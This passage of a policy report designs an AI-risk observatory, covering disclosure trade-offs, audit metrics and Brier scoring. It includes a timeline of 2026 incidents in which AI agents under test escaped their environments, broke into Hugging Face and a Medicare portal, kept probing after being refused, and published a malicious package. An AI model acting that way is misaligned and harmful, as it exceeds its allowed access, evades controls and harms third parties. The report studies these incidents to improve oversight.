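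For cyberattacks, the objection is weaker, because criminals already know that AI is useful. The International AI Safety Report describes underground markets selling ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attack requires. ITPro quotes Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout calling AI tools "a standard part of the attacker toolkit". A bulletin is more likely to inform people such as the managers of a clinic's computers, who don't follow model releases and can respond by installing updates sooner.

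But some cyber findings could help attackers choose a model, such as AISI's comparison of what a simulated attack costs with different models. Attackers could also work out those costs from public prices in an afternoon. Defenders need the comparison too, because the low cost of an attack with the cheapest model suggests that even targets with little worth stealing may now be worth attacking. On balance, AISI was right to publish it. A ranking of which models most often comply with requests to write ransomware would be harder to justify, since attackers would need more effort to collect that information themselves and defenders such as hospitals could do little with it.

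The observatory can test any publication by asking how much work it would save an attacker and what a defender could do with it. Findings about biology often fail both parts of this test. The UN panel judges that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that scientists still poorly understand the extent of the risk. A clinic can't install an update against a new pathogen. Yet complete silence would achieve little, because in 2025 several developers publicly strengthened their safeguards after tests couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The observatory could therefore publish whether it thinks the overall biological risk has risen, fallen or stayed the same, without naming the models or the tasks. It should send the full results to the health agency and the police on the same day, so that they can act without waiting for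 the next bulletin.

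## Testing whether the observatory works

After paying for three years of bulletins and alerts, a finance ministry will want to know what it got for the money. Five measures together can show this reasonably well. The auditors below are examples, and no government appears to use this scheme yet.

| Measure | Definition | What the observatory must keep | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Days from a warning to the event or decision it should inform; negative if the warning came afterwards | A dated copy of every warning | National audit office |
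| Events missed | Share of events on an outside list for which the observatory gave no warning | Every report it received, including those it rejected | A university team, which also compiles the list |
| False alarms | Share of alerts that later evidence contradicted | The outcome of each alert | Two analysts from another agency |
| Forecast accuracy | Average Brier score, explained below | Each forecast, with its date and the rule for settling it | Statistics office |
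| Decisions changed | Decisions that officials would have made differently without the observatory | Officials' plans from before and after each warning | National audit office |

The observatory should publish all five measures together, because it can easily improve one by making another worse. For example, if it raised an alert every week, it would miss nothing but raise many false alarms.

Average lead times can mislead because they leave out missed events. An observatory that gave ten days' warning of two events and missed eight others would have an average lead time of ten days. Ten days may also be too short to be useful. In a speech reported in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a central monitoring service had cut the time government took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Ten days' warning would have been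 just enough for such a fix, but only after the service was introduced.

Some alerts never get a clear answer, so the auditors should sort every alert into confirmed, contradicted or unresolved after 90 days, and publish the total for each. They should then compare the share of false alarms with the share the observatory had told officials to expect.

Whether a warning changed a decision is the hardest thing to audit, because an official may call a bulletin useful out of politeness. An auditor should count a decision as changed only if a document from before the warning shows a different plan. The British improvement from 50 days to eight, for example, shouldn't be credited to an observatory unless a memo shows that the observatory's findings led to it.

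Audit offices already do similar work. In *Managing the Privacy of Client Information in Services Australia* (2025), the Australian National Audit Office, whose auditor-general reports to parliament, examined the agency that runs the country's health insurance payments. The audit found that the agency had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The law required the agency to report these breaches, so a duty to report does not guarantee prompt reports.

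The auditor must be free to choose which events and dates to examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their work to events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page analysis was valuable, but those dates excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' entry into one of OpenAI's computer clusters on 19 July.

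### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasts are enough to show how it works:

- 80% chance, and the event happened: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 60% chance, and the event didn't happen: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

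The average is 0.20. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, so lower is better.

A low score can still be worthless if the events are rare. Suppose a serious AI event occurs in 1% of months. An observatory that forecast a 0% chance every month would score 0.01, which looks superb. The auditor should therefore compare the score with that of a simple rival, for instance one who always forecasts the historical rate:

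skill = 1 − (observatory's score / rival's score)

The rival who forecasts 1% every month scores 0.0099, so the observatory's skill is slightly below zero. Forecasts about more frequent events, such as when an open-weight model will match a particular test result, are better evidence of how well the analysts forecast.

A ministry shouldn't close an observatory or promote its director because of one year's Brier score, since one year's forecasts prove little. Suppose an observatory makes 20 unrelated forecasts a year, gives each a 70% chance, and is exactly right about the odds. Its expected score is 0.21, but luck could easily put its score for the year anywhere from 0.13 to 0.29. In a bad year it would do worse than somebody who always said 50%. Over five years and 100 forecasts, the range narrows to about 0.17 to 0.25.

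### The intrusions of 2026

In four sets of incidents in 2026, AI agents that developers were training or testing got into other organisations' systems. These events allow a retrospective test, which is to go through the dates in order and work out what an observatory could have known from public sources on each one.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11 July. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

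The Australian case has the best independent record. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, a delay of 83 days. The often-quoted figure of 84 days counts from 18 June in universal time to 10 September in Australian time.

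Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives only a month, April, for its earliest incidents, so the delay has to be a range. The evidence on Google is much thinner. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian local news site bzh.life, mentions that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a security test in May. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's incidents in April.

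| Intrusion | Began | Developer knew | Victim knew | Public knew | From start to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | 11 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare portal, by an OpenAI agent | 19 June | By 12 August | Emailed on 10 September, read on 11 September | 24 September | 97 days |
| Three organisations, by Claude models | April | 24 July | Notified from 27 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
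| Three companies, by a Gemini model | May | Unclear | Unclear | By late September | About four months |

An observatory that read every disclosure on the day it appeared would have given no specific warning before any of these intrusions, so all its lead times would have been negative. In April, about three months before the Hugging Face attack, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network, and the observatory could have given a general warning then. But a warning that "AI models can now attack networks" wouldn't have identified a developer's own test as the source of the attack, so an auditor should credit it only if it led somebody to strengthen their defences.

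The observatory could have helped more once the first disclosure appeared. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face wrote that the attack was carried out by an autonomous agent system that appeared to be built on software for security research, and that nobody yet knew which model was behind it. That day, an observatory could have asked every developer known to run hacking tests whether its agents had reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were still moving through OpenAI's own network, and the company didn't notice them until a security alert on 19 July. The question might have led OpenAI to find them three days earlier. An observatory that waited for Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, would have asked too late.

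Disclosure also prompted other companies to look for incidents of their own. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and had found all three of its incidents by the next day. OpenAI found the Australian breach when it reviewed its earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face attack. Agents had been getting into other people's systems for months, and the companies discovered much of this only when they searched their records. After each serious incident, an observatory can encourage such searches by asking every developer whether it has checked for similar ones.

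These dates reveal a fault in the illustrative alert levels from earlier. The Hugging Face notice would have triggered "Check" on 16 July, and Anthropic's disclosure "Prepare" on 30 July, which was 41 days after the Medicare breach but 42 days before Services Australia heard of it. The action at "Prepare" was to limit what an organisation's own AI agents can reach, which wouldn't have helped Services Australia because the agent belonged to somebody else.

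A better action would have been to tell agencies to search their logs from April onward for signs of outside agents. The logs probably contained some. According to bzh.life, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the system had repeatedly refused the agent, which kept looking for another way in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would investigate why its own systems had failed to detect the breach. Even with the improved action, this test is biased in the observatory's favor, because anyone designing alert levels after the event knows what they need to catch. A fairer test would use events that happen after the rules are fixed.

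### What an observatory could have found

The next table separates evidence that an observatory could have obtained from evidence that only companies or victims held.

| Fact | Could an observatory have found it? | What might have revealed it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents had attacked Hugging Face | Yes, on 16 July | Little, since the company published within days |
| The agents were OpenAI's | No, but it could have asked | An earlier search of OpenAI's records |
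| Credentials for Hugging Face accounts were exposed online | Yes, possibly before the attack | A routine search for exposed credentials |
| Claude had uploaded a malicious software package | The package, perhaps, but not its author | An earlier search of Anthropic's records |
| An agent had entered the Medicare portal | No | Services Australia's logs, or a duty to report |
| OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment in May | No | A duty to report near misses |

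The exposed credentials were the best opportunity for prevention. On 10 July an OpenAI agent found 14 of them on the internet, where anyone else could have found them, which let it change material on Hugging Face. An observatory could search for such credentials and report them to the issuing company without checking whether they worked, since testing them might be illegal. This would have closed one route into Hugging Face, although agents that also discovered unknown software flaws might have found another.

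Other traces were public but meant little to outsiders. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of software for the Python programming language. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security software removed it. An observatory might have noticed the removal, but nothing about it would have shown that Anthropic was involved. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a similar problem with an internal OpenAI model. The company had told the model to post only to an internal chat service, but it found a way out of its test environment and proposed a code change on GitHub, where the tested model's proposal would have looked like any other.

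A duty to report would have exposed the Medicare breach sooner, but only by a few weeks. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and the company took another 29 days to send the email. If the law had given OpenAI 15 days from 12 August, as California's does for the incidents it covers, the notice would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier. A 24-hour limit would have saved four weeks. Neither rule would have shortened the first 54 days, before the company found the breach. In Anthropic's case, nearly all the delay came before the company identified the incidents, because it notified the victims within three days of doing so.

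Governments that want earlier reports should therefore also require developers to check their agents' activity regularly, because victims can't be relied on to notice. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it is an AI company that used AI to defend itself.

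A duty to report near misses might have achieved more than any other rule. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. A report in early June could have let an observatory warn likely targets more than a month ahead. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant the earlier activity was, so a vague duty might have produced no report. The law would need a simple trigger, such as any unauthorised connection from a test environment to the internet.

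The Australian government added delays of its own. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for public tip-offs that Services Australia checked once a day, and staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the email. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had an easier opportunity to tell the government when he met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but he didn't raise the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays Guardian Australia. An observatory could prevent some of this delay by giving every developer a telephone number that an official answers at all hours.

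The first notice also needed correcting. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. OpenAI then published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) on 28 September. Its list of what the agent had retrieved from the portal, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), includes credentials. The IT-Online article also describes activity at three other Australian public bodies, including the Victorian health department, where agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics. An observatory should record a developer's first account as a claim and compare it with later ones, and an auditor should check that it did.

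Auditors should also measure delays using the date of an observatory's first entry about an event. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry for 1 September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a month after Anthropic's disclosure. The monitor may not have been slow, because the entry also covers safety changes that Anthropic made after the breaches and may not be the first about them.

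### Models that outsiders never see

Unreleased models are another blind spot. The main attacker at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the Medicare agent ran on another experimental, internal-only model. An observatory that tested every model on sale would have tested neither, and the OpenAI products it did test would have had fuller safeguards than these two models.

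Tests of released models would still have provided some evidence. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face. Testing a released model can therefore give outsiders a rough idea of what similar unreleased models can do, provided they know those models exist.

Published work can reveal what an unreleased model can do. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. An observatory could pay mathematicians to check a sample, and many of the manuscripts come with proofs that a computer can verify. If the work is correct, it establishes a minimum for what the model can do.

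But the manuscripts don't show how many problems the model failed to solve, what each success cost, or how much help people gave it. They also can't show whether the model is equally good at finding flaws in hospital software. They don't include the date the model first became able to do this work, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how far behind the observatory's indicators were.

Where it can, the observatory should publish two values for an indicator: the best result from a released model and the best credible result from any model. When a company releases a model, the observatory should ask when the company's staff first used it and record how long before release that was. The average of these intervals will be too short because it leaves out models that companies never release. The bulletin should list those models on a separate line, even if the only entry is "existence confirmed,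 capability unknown".

Agreements with AI safety institutes may not close this gap. Narayan said that Britain had been working to retain its institute's access to the most powerful models "before they are released". An agreement worded that way could exclude a research model with no release date, like the one that attacked Hugging Face. A government negotiating access should ask for access to begin when a model's capabilities pass an agreed level, whatever the company plans to do with it. An observatory without such access can ask each developer every quarter whether any internal model is substantially better at hacking than its best product.

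### Signs that an observatory is failing

An observatory can decline long before anyone closes it. Readers can watch for four signs without waiting for an audit.

One late bulletin may mean only that an analyst was ill. Two in a row, or one that appears just after an election, suggest that the office lacks staff or that somebody is interfering. Software should publish the indicator table on schedule, with unchecked figures labelled, and the director should have to explain any missing analysis to the legislature within a week. A bulletin should appear even when nothing has changed, because a lapse can otherwise go unnoticed, as happened with Canada's disease alerts in 2019.

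An office under pressure may find it easier to drop an embarrassing indicator without explanation than to change the figure. When it drops one, it should publish the last value, the reason for stopping and the name of the replacement, and run the old and new indicators together for at least two issues. Outsiders can check that it does by tracking changes to its website. ANU Cybernetics' *Timeline* does this for Australian government agencies' public statements about how they use AI. A program collects the statements every day and shows which words have changed, and the timeline lists more than 400 changes. A university could run a similar program on an observatory's website at little cost.

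**The observatory may make no forecasts that could prove wrong.** An annual assessment's warning that risks "could increase significantly" cannot be proved wrong. The auditor should check whether each of the assessment's statements about the future has a date by which it could be shown to be false. If few do, the observatory should have to publish at least 20 forecasts a year that an outsider can score. Outsiders should choose half of the questions, since analysts who choose them all can pick easy ones.

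**Dependence on the companies it observes.** A developer can influence an observatory by lending it staff, funding it or supplying data that nobody else can check. Bollinger and colleagues consider lasting funding from outside the industry the most effective structural change available to independent monitors. They suggest that philanthropy could fund such a body now, although donors may also own shares in AI companies. The observatory should publish its funding sources and its senior staff's previous employers, and nobody on loan from a developer should work on findings about that developer or its rivals.

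Dependence on developers' data is harder to avoid. Anthropic supplied every date in its own case, and OpenAI supplied most of the dates in its two cases. For each indicator, the observatory should show what would remain without the information that only the developer could confirm, and it should look for records from other sources. For example, the documents on the Medicare breach, which became public after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them, independently showed when OpenAI's email arrived and revealed nine days of delay inside the government.
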